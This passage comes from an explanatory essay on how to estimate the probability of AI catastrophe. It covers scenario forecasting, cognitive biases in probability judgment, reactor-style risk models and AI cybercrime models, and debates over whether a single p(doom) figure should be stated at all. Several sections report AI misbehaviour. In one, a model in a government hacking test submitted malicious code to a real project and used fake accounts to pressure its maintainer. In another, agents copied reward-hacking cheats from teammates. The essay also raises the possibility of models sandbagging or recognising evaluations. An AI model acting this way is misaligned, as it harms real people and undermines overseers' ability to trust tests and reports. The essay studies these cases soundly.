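Choosing the most likely event at every point would also have produced an unlikely story. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. It probably won't happen in any given month, but the chance that five years pass without it is only 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. He thinks the team probably should have included more surprises.

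The team has revised its dates several times. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, began writing, 2027 was his median for AI that could automate all human work. By publication, the team still thought 2027 the most likely year, but its medians were later. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the team's models, three of the forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again at the start of 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July.

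The largest revision came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had in the past, mostly thanks to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that the acceleration was five months ahead of the story. They all now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a company in 2027 would probably do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

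This is an impressive record for a story that many readers considered absurdly fast, and it supports giving more weight to scenarios of fast progress. But it is little evidence of which ending to expect, because both endings share the same events up to the point where they branch, and those events are equally probable under both. Evidence for the deadly ending would have to concern the goals of AI systems, or how companies and governments respond to warnings.

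The team's next scenario comes with both a probability and a risk of catastrophe, which is rarer. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what its authors recommend, an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast episode, report that the authors give this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. The scenario therefore adds 0.75 to 3 percentage points to his p(doom). He also considers every alternative worse. If that means a higher risk of catastrophe, his total must be above 15%, however likely he thinks each alternative is.

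### Which outcome is the default

Critch and Tsimerman list five routes to destruction, and survival looks difficult because humanity has to avoid them all. Cappelen and colleagues instead list four protections that have to fail before humanity is destroyed, which makes destruction look difficult. People who have thought about AI risk for years disagree about whether survival or destruction is harder to bring about.

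Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that most possible futures end in ruin and only a narrow path avoids it. He was responding to readers who thought he believed the reverse. To avoid ruin, he thinks humanity needs a technical solution to alignment, organisations that can handle the technology safely, and a plan for using it that stops anyone else from destroying the world. He put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, without counting misuse.

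Soares anticipates the reply that he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He accepts that the problems are connected, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one is more likely to solve the others. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances, and adding problems to the list cannot push it below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This is a good answer, but it means that his 90% comes more from one judgment, that people will handle AI about as badly as he thinks the US government handled Covid-19, than from the list.

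A reader also objected that the argument assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. If such an AI is 95% likely to appear but has only an even chance of winning, the risk is 47.5%. A defender of Soares replied that only one of the early systems has to be capable enough. But having many systems adds less to the chance that one succeeds if the same obstacles stop all of them. For example, all plans to kill people with a new pathogen require materials, laboratories and tests, and people can defend themselves or cut the power. How often an AI would get past such obstacles depends on facts about laboratories and power grids, and better evidence could change either side's answer.

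Soares and Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) made the argument famous. Soares restated its conditional form in September 2026, writing in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like present techniques, everyone will most likely die. He also gives an unconditional figure in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, a more than 50% chance that humanity does not have another decade.

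Many sceptics think catastrophe, rather than survival, requires a long chain of events. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that grows without limit. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually surpass humans. His argument does not depend on a stricter definition of intelligence. Recent progress favours Alexander on whether AI will surpass people. Pinker's separate point about experiments matters for how quickly a superhuman AI could act.

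Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, suspects a more general error: people arguing for high risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. She offered this only as a weak guess that might be unfair. If there is pressure to build AI that pursues goals, they expect AI to pursue them with extreme persistence almost at once. If a regulation would miss some dangerous projects, they call it worthless, and if a delay cannot last forever, they count it as no delay. In practice, the outcome often depends on how strong such forces are. In the four-case example, a treaty with a moderate chance of being signed and enforced shifts some probability from a case with a 55% risk to one with a 10% risk. Optimists can make the same mistake, and sometimes speak as if any warning would be enough to make people fix the problem.

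Part of the dispute is about the word "default". One person who discussed Christiano's breakdown put the chance of disaster at 95% or more if attempts to govern AI are ineffective, whereas Christiano put it at 50% if nobody makes an effort. If "ineffective" means not good enough to deal with whatever danger exists, disaster follows almost by definition. Christiano's condition leaves open that the danger may be small enough for ordinary commercial care to handle.

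Soares objected to Carlsmith's model that dividing any outcome into steps makes it look improbable. A forecaster will notice this error only by listing the requirements for both survival and catastrophe. Suppose the forecaster lists five requirements for each outcome and gives every requirement a 70% chance. Each outcome then gets a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. One of the two must happen, so their probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 34%. In the missing 66%, at least one requirement on each list fails. If every item were required, humanity could neither survive nor suffer a catastrophe in those futures. So either some of the items are not required, or the forecaster's probabilities are too low.

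Gowers entered this dispute without having taken a side. He sorts the arguments into layers, starting with the objections that occur to everyone, followed by the standard replies and then the replies to those. He admits that until recently all his own objections belonged to the first layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would have to be able to want things before it could want to kill us, and that it was far from clear that AI could. The recording was never released, he suspects because his arguments were too elementary.

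The objection that AI will never want anything applies to only one of Critch and Tsimerman's five routes, loss of control to an AI with its own aims, which is the danger Yudkowsky mainly has in mind. The other four remain even if the objection is right, because in those either people intend to kill or nobody does.

Gowers also says that he had avoided the subject partly because he feared what he might have to do if he came to believe in a 30% risk. This is a reason to be careful about interpreting the silence of clever people who have not looked at the question. He found the book better than he had expected, but after reading it he was still far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. He does argue that a small effect would be worth having, because if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives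 on average.

### How the description changes the estimate

Psychologists have measured how an event's description affects how probable people think it is. In a 1983 study, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told students about Linda, an outspoken woman who had been concerned with social justice at university. They asked 142 of them whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

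Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The geometric mean of the answers was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe even though it could not be more likely than the suspension alone.

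A detailed scenario does the same for AI catastrophe. Lifland says that a story feels more real and pressing to readers than an abstract argument, and that this was one reason for writing *AI 2027*. This helps scenarios get attention, but readers should raise their p(doom) only if the story shows them a route to catastrophe that they had wrongly considered impossible or had never thought of, not simply because they can now picture it.

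A list of alternatives can have a similar effect without any error of logic in the individual answers. Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained this in 1994 with support theory. People judge descriptions of events, they proposed, and each description has a certain amount of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

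People usually give an event a higher total probability when it is broken into named parts, because the names remind them of possibilities they had overlooked. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking students how likely it was that a person's death had a given cause. One group put natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and its answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figures were 32% when judged as a whole and 53% when the parts were judged separately and added up.

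Listing the causes did not consistently improve accuracy. About 92% of deaths were natural and 8% unnatural, so the lists brought the estimate for natural deaths closer to the truth and moved the estimate for unnatural deaths further from it. Expertise offers limited protection against this effect. In an earlier study that Tversky and Koehler cite, car mechanics gave a 22% chance that a car had failed to start because of something other than the battery, the fuel system or the engine. This rose to 44% when the researchers named some of the other causes.

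Suppose someone feels four times as much support for survival as for doom. Her judged p(doom) is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. She reads about five routes to extinction, which doubles the support for doom, and her estimate rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. If she had instead read about four ways to survive, and this had doubled the support for survival, her estimate would have fallen to 1/(1 + 8), or 11%. Reading about both returns her to 20%, and her estimate can change in each of these ways without her learning any new facts about AI.

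So the direction of the bias depends on how a writer presents the details. An outcome seems more probable when the writer tells a vivid story about it or lists separate routes to it, and less probable when the writer lists requirements whose probabilities must be multiplied. A forecaster can reduce the bias by describing survival and catastrophe in equal detail and checking that her probabilities for all the cases add up to 100%, though these steps don't determine what the probabilities should be.

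### Using scenarios without trusting their weights

A measure that lowers the risk in all four cases of the example lowers the total risk whatever the weights are. Other measures help in one case and do harm in another, so their overall effect depends on the weights. Barak worries, for example, that restricting advanced AI to a few trusted users would reduce misuse but make it easier for a small group to seize power. If such a restriction lowered the risk in the fast case by 10 percentage points and raised it in the gradual case by 4, it would reduce the overall risk as long as the fast case was more than 40% as likely as the gradual one. With weights of 20% and 35%, the fast case is about 57% as likely, so the restriction would reduce the overall risk slightly. A government would only have to judge whether that ratio is above 40%, which is easier than defending an exact p(doom).

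Scenarios can also reveal conflicts between goals that look compatible. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because there is no disaster, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that safety researchers should prepare to turn any accident or near miss into support for a ban, not that people should allow accidents. Someone who simply multiplied the four survival stories' chances of failure could easily overlook that success in one might make another less likely.

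Scenario writers can learn from the endings they fail to make realistic. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team spent some time trying to write a good ending for *AI 2027* that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months to solve. Everything they tried required unrealistic behaviour from governments. This is weak evidence that no realistic ending exists, since another team might have found one, and the agreement in *AI 2040* is a later attempt. But it showed that the team's hopes were most fragile where they depended on how much delay governments could realistically secure.

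Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends the same approach to AI. It points out that an official cannot learn from a 20% forecast whether any particular action would change that probability. It recommends that planners choose scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, and decide in advance which observations would make them change course. Its examples, both measurable, are AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own and the automation of more than half of AI research.

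## Risk models and evidence from real systems

A scenario supports a probability better when somebody has measured how often some of its steps happen. Engineers use such measurements to estimate the risk of accidents that have never occurred. US aviation guidance, for example, requires that failures which would prevent a safe landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such event in 114,155 aircraft-years. No manufacturer can test a new design for that long, so engineers calculate the risk from what they know about the parts.

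### Event trees, fault trees and networks

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches into what could happen next. Suppose a pipe in a nuclear reactor breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. The emergency cooling then either works or fails, and if it fails, the building around the reactor either holds the radioactive material or leaks. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

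A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. In this example, the cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power goes out. Each pump has a 2% chance of failing when needed, and the power has a 0.1% chance. If these failures are independent, the cooling fails with a probability of about 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.001, or 0.14%. If the building then leaks one time in ten, a radioactive release after a broken pipe should happen about once in seven million years of operation.

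Operators test pumps regularly, so there are good data for that part of the tree. There are few observations of how a containment building performs when a core melts, so the probability that it fails has to come from calculations and structured expert judgment.

Sometimes two parts fail for the same reason. If one maintenance mistake can disable both pumps, and such mistakes account for a tenth of each pump's failures, the chance that both fail rises from 0.04% to about 0.23%. A Bayesian network can show this in a diagram where arrows run from causes to effects, with a table of probabilities for each event given its direct causes. Here "maintenance mistake" would have an arrow to each pump. If engineers learn that one pump has failed, they can also use the network to update the probability that the other has failed too, which rises from 2% to about 12%.

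### The reactor study of 1975

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study put the chance of a reactor core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

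Three years later, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Commission. The group thought the methods were sound and recommended using them more widely. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Many of the data were inadequate, some of the statistics were questionable, and nobody knew how to quantify failures with a common cause. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

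Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. One accident cannot refute the study's estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, but the estimate implied only a few percent chance of a core melt by then, because American plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years. The study did better at finding weak points, having identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Both played a part in the accident.

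### From a benchmark score to an estimate of damage

Murray and his colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, want to apply this kind of analysis to AI. They have tried their six-step method in detail only on cybercrime, in a companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combined types of attacker, target and method of attack. This can produce hundreds of combinations, and the team kept nine, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states.

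2. **Split each scenario into parameters.** The expected damage per year is the number of attackers × attempts per attacker × the probability that an attempt succeeds × the damage per success. To estimate the probability of success, the team divides an attack into stages, such as getting into a network and gaining control of it, and conditions each stage on the one before.

3. **Estimate the parameters without AI.** The team used crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, and had an expert review the result. To test this review, it replaced three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario with false ones and invented reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was one expert, who knew that some figures might be false.

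4. **Choose indicators of what AI can do.** The team used two benchmarks, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of hacking competition problems, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards.

5. **Link the indicators to the parameters.** For each parameter, experts considered about five tasks of increasing difficulty. They answered questions of the form: if this is the hardest task an AI can reliably solve, how likely is a criminal group with access to that AI to succeed at this stage? They gave a lowest and highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their answers and gave new ones.

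6. **Simulate.** A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution. Because all the values in a draw come from the same person, the simulation keeps the correlations within each person's views, which Bates's simulation of AI risk had lost. Each expert has the same weight, whatever their record on questions with known answers.

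An invented example shows how moderate increases multiply. If 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success causes $300,000 of damage, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 30 and the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $72 million, or 2.4 times as much, although neither parameter has doubled.

### What the cybercrime models produced

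In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated damage. Systems able to solve all the tasks in both benchmarks would increase it much further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, and all four parameters contributed to the increase. However, the proportion of scenarios with increased damage is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because the team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

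The size of the increase is much less certain. Nine security experts provided estimates for one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's data and demand a ransom. This took so much work that the team had a language model answer for the other eight scenarios, as five different security experts. When the team tried both methods on the ransom scenario, the language model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the quantities are multiplied together, if two are both 70% lower, the total is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of what it would have been. The increase in risk estimated by the human experts was in places more than ten times the language model's.

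The human answers had problems too. One expert's value for attackers with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer however difficult the task was. Perhaps experts whose best guess was far from the group's average should have given wider ranges, but some hardly did. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

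People can check these models against what happens and correct them, which they can't do with a p(doom). One model predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransom gangs will carry out many more attacks, enough that security firms should notice. Murray and colleagues would count it as strong evidence against a model if it predicted ten times the damage and nobody observed an increase.

### Why loss of control is harder to model

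Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts, who considered validation one of the least developed parts of the field. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened. Most of the models also treat parameters as independent, although an AI that gets better at one stage of an attack usually gets better at others. Estimating how the parameters depend on each other would be a large task, since ten parameters form 45 pairs.

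A model also covers only the scenarios that somebody included, so many workshop participants saw the results as lower bounds. The results are lower bounds only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high. Adding detail does not help when data are scarce, because it can make a guess look precise. Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models on different assumptions. Even if the models give different estimates of the total damage, the same defence may reduce it most in all of them. Researchers can also test single parts of a model, for example by measuring how much better novices perform at a hacking task with AI than without it.

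Murray and colleagues believe their method can also be applied to loss of control, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm. But models of loss of control would lack much of what makes the cybercrime models credible.

| What the model needs | AI-assisted cybercrime | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline without AI | Years of crime records | None, because the danger comes from the AI itself |
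| An agreed list of steps | A widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics | No equivalent |
| An indicator | Tests of hacking skill | Tests of skill, and of behaviour that may change when nobody is testing |
| Feedback | Attacks happen constantly | A full loss of control could happen only once |

The third row matters most. A criminal already wants to commit the crime, so the modeller mainly needs to know how much the AI helps. For loss of control, the modeller also has to know what the AI will try to do. If a system deliberately does badly on tests of dangerous skills, every estimate based on its scores will be too low. This is a common-cause failure, which was also difficult to handle in the reactor study.

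The method also estimates average damage and its uncertainty, and can understate the risk when rare extreme events account for most of the harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately. They also expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That expectation is reasonable for crime next year, but a forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 is almost entirely about rare, unprecedented events. A causal model of loss of control can still show which probabilities someone would have to defend. Most would be judgments, though, and the 1978 reviewers found that the uncertainty was understated even where engineers had records of pumps and valves.

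### How far evidence should move an estimate

Forecasters have no record of AI catastrophes, but they can still learn from how existing AI systems behave. They multiply their prior odds by the likelihood ratio of what they observe, and how much the percentage changes depends heavily on the probability they started with.

| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 10 | Ratio needed to reach 20% |
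|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 250 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 25 |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 2.25 |

The 250 is the odds of a 20% probability (1 to 4) divided by the odds of a 0.1% probability (1 to 999). Five independent findings, each with a ratio of 3, would nearly be enough, since 3⁵ is 243. So a sceptic at 0.1% who hardly reacts to one alarming report may be updating correctly. If she still hasn't moved after five such reports, she thinks either that their ratios are much lower than 3 or that they all describe the same fact.

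A forecaster also has to account for how the evidence came to be reported. Suppose AI systems misbehave in 1% of tests in a safe world and in 5% of tests in a dangerous one. After 500 tests, the chance of at least one failure is 99.3% in the safe world and almost 100% in the dangerous one. News that an AI misbehaved in at least one test would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1. A count of 25 failures would be strong evidence of danger, because one would expect only five in the safe world.

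### An alignment failure in a test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations. The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

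The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but models from other companies gave similar results.

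A pessimist would say she expected this. Anthropic had trained the model to behave well, but it still deceived and attacked people when under pressure to complete a task. The model's statements about harm did not predict its actions, so asking a more powerful system about its intentions may not help either. She might think such a result 60% likely in a world heading for catastrophe and 20% likely otherwise, a likelihood ratio of 3.

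An optimist would point out that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Cyber Daily, the institute also said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The attack was a means of finishing an assigned task, not of gaining power for the model. The behaviour also seems avoidable. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the run from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. An optimist might think the result 60% likely in a dangerous world and 50% likely in a safe one, a ratio of 1.2.

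The optimist could even argue for a ratio below 1. In the most dangerous worlds, an AI that wanted power might hide this during tests, so an open failure would be a little less likely there. Such a failure would also warn people. A ratio of 0.8 would move a person from 10% to about 8%, compared with 25% under the pessimist's ratio and about 12% under the optimist's first one.

If the model had simply been mistaken about whether its targets were real, correcting the mistake should have reduced the attacks. The researchers edited the model's summary of its progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This counts against explaining the incident as mere confusion. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take such behaviour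 seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated.

The better behaviour of newer models is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on whether it came from improved training or from the models recognising that they were being tested. Improved training would be reassuring, but if the models recognised the test, good results in future tests would be less informative.

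### Cheating that spreads among agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how AI agents influence one another. In 17 experiments, he gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. It could instead submit honest code and fail, or report the faulty test.

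When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not reliably prevent other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw these cheats also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

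A pessimist would take the study to show that testing one agent at a time can miss a serious problem. Suppose five agents are meant to check one another, and each has a 7% chance of cheating. If they decided independently, all five would cheat about once in 600,000 cases. But if each of the others had a 94% chance of cheating after one agent's cheating was accepted, all five would cheat in roughly a quarter of cases. Plans to supervise powerful AI with other AI would then be much weaker than they look.

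An optimist could argue that the agents may have misunderstood the rules rather than wanted to break them. Of the lone agents told in a single sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 44% cheated, compared with about 6% of team agents who were not told this and had no earlier submissions to look at. Many agents also said they copied a cheat because it had been accepted. Simple remedies also reduced cheating. When the record did not mark a cheat as accepted, one cheating teammate led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent and two after a second warning. When the networks moved on to a new problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

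Both sides have awkward results to explain. Warnings worked much less well after the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% against 32%), though this difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5's good record may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than its OpenAI rival. But 14 of the 17 experiments used a single model, most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all involved programming. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread among agents, but much weaker evidence about whether humanity will lose control of AI.

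### The likelihood ratio depends on a causal model

Two people can agree about what a study found and still disagree about its likelihood ratio for catastrophe. Suppose Mira and Tom both put the risk at 10%, and both attribute nine of those ten percentage points to a scenario in which companies widely deploy AI systems that seriously violate limits set by humans, despite their training. Mira thinks this scenario is quite likely but that people would usually contain the damage. Tom thinks it is unlikely but would often end in catastrophe.

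Both accept that one finding is nine times as likely if training fails in this way as if it works. A second finding is equally strong evidence of failure, and the two findings are independent once we know whether training fails.

| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that training fails in this way | 45% | 18% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 20% | 50% |
| Probability of catastrophe at the start | 10% | 10% |
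| After the first finding | 18% | 34% |
| After both findings | 20% | 47% |

Mira thinks the first finding is only about twice as probable in worlds heading for catastrophe as in others, because she expects many worlds to survive badly behaved AI. Tom thinks it is 4.6 times as probable. The second finding barely changes Mira's estimate, since she is already nearly sure that training fails. Even if they were both certain that it fails, she would put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and Tom would put it at 50%.

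Further demonstrations of misbehaviour will therefore not bring Mira and Tom closer to agreement. They need evidence about how well people contain an AI that misbehaves, the same question that accounted for much of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters. The July incident provides a little of that evidence. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and investigated, but that some agents had already acted against real people by then. Mira can point out that people noticed and that the attack failed, while Tom can answer that a more capable system might have succeeded before anyone looked.

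## Whether a single probability should be given at all

Mira and Tom both started at 10% but disagreed about almost everything behind the figure. Some critics think such a number does more harm than good, at least when governments rely on it.

The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI lack the justification that public policy needs. They do not object to forecasting in general. In their October 2026 preface to a reissue of the essay, they call numerical forecasts a good thing, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They also accept that private companies may find a p(doom) useful.

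Narayanan and Kapoor hold governments to a higher standard because governments can impose burdens on people. If officials forbid companies to release AI models openly, the people who lose out deserve a reason, and a forecaster's bare estimate of 10% is not a reason. If two writers announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, we would ask for their evidence. A forecaster could support an estimate with past frequencies, a theory, or a record of good judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for extinction through AI.

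### No reference class

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder for an event such as Greece leaving the euro, which could be compared with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

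A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, the blog that published the essay, suggested encounters between societies with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, as a closer match. But this comparison applies only if AI becomes more capable than people and independent of them, and the disagreement is largely about whether that will happen.

Alexander makes a more general reply in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that someone who knew nothing about the question should say 50%, and that most people find this absurd because they do know something. For instance, most technologies have not destroyed the world, though AI seems more likely to do so than a minor invention such as a new way of cracking walnuts. This shows that there is some evidence to weigh, but not how far from 50% it should move anyone.

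Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to support a single probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which larger death tolls become rarer in a regular pattern. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives about a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. But the pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends it over seven more. If larger attacks became rarer even slightly faster than the pattern implies, the chance could be a thousand times lower.

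### No theory to deduce from

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Researchers can use physics and data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin world agriculture.

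Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and politics. Some researchers have tried to predict how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming it needs about as much as a human brain. Even a correct prediction would not show whether people could control such an AI. Step-by-step models such as Carlsmith's do not provide an equivalent either, because their inputs are mostly judgments.

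Malcolm Sharpe, another commenter on AI Snake Oil, argues that probabilities are useless for AI risk because it has no baseline that leaves out human action. An astronomer can calculate the risk from asteroids assuming nobody tries to deflect them, and a government can use that figure to decide whether to try. But without human action there would be no AI, and companies have commercial reasons to keep their systems controllable anyway.

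A government considering a law can compare the risk with the law to the risk without it, and both estimates can allow for everything else people are likely to do. But this comparison needs two probabilities, and the p(doom) people usually state may be neither of them.

### Judgments that nobody can check

Without data or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction through AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

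The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz draws a similar conclusion in the Irish Times article *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Predictions vary widely, she says, because "we are clueless". Yet she also thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than more worried forecasters, a view that is hard to hold without some idea of which risks are more likely.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends stating the numbers anyway. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus when she wrote it, points out that critics also make forecasts, but in words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, discuss policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible". Words are less precise than numbers. Alexander says that "unlikely" covers both a 5% and a 25% chance of reaching Mars by 2050, though a space agency would plan very differently for each. Narayanan and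 Kapoor answer that people misread numbers as well. For example, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by describing herself as a techno-optimist with a p(doom) of 15%.

Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, newspapers and politicians called an invasion improbable, a distinct possibility and out of the question. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. This is a good argument for giving probabilities of war, but a weaker one for AI extinction, because nobody would be alive afterwards to check whether the forecast had risen for good reason.

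Hickman's last argument is that numbers show where people disagree. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures contradict each other, because a 1% chance of the risk rising to one in a thousand means it must already be at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. The mistake supports her argument, since nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said "very unlikely" and "more concerned".

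### Can a track record reveal exaggeration?

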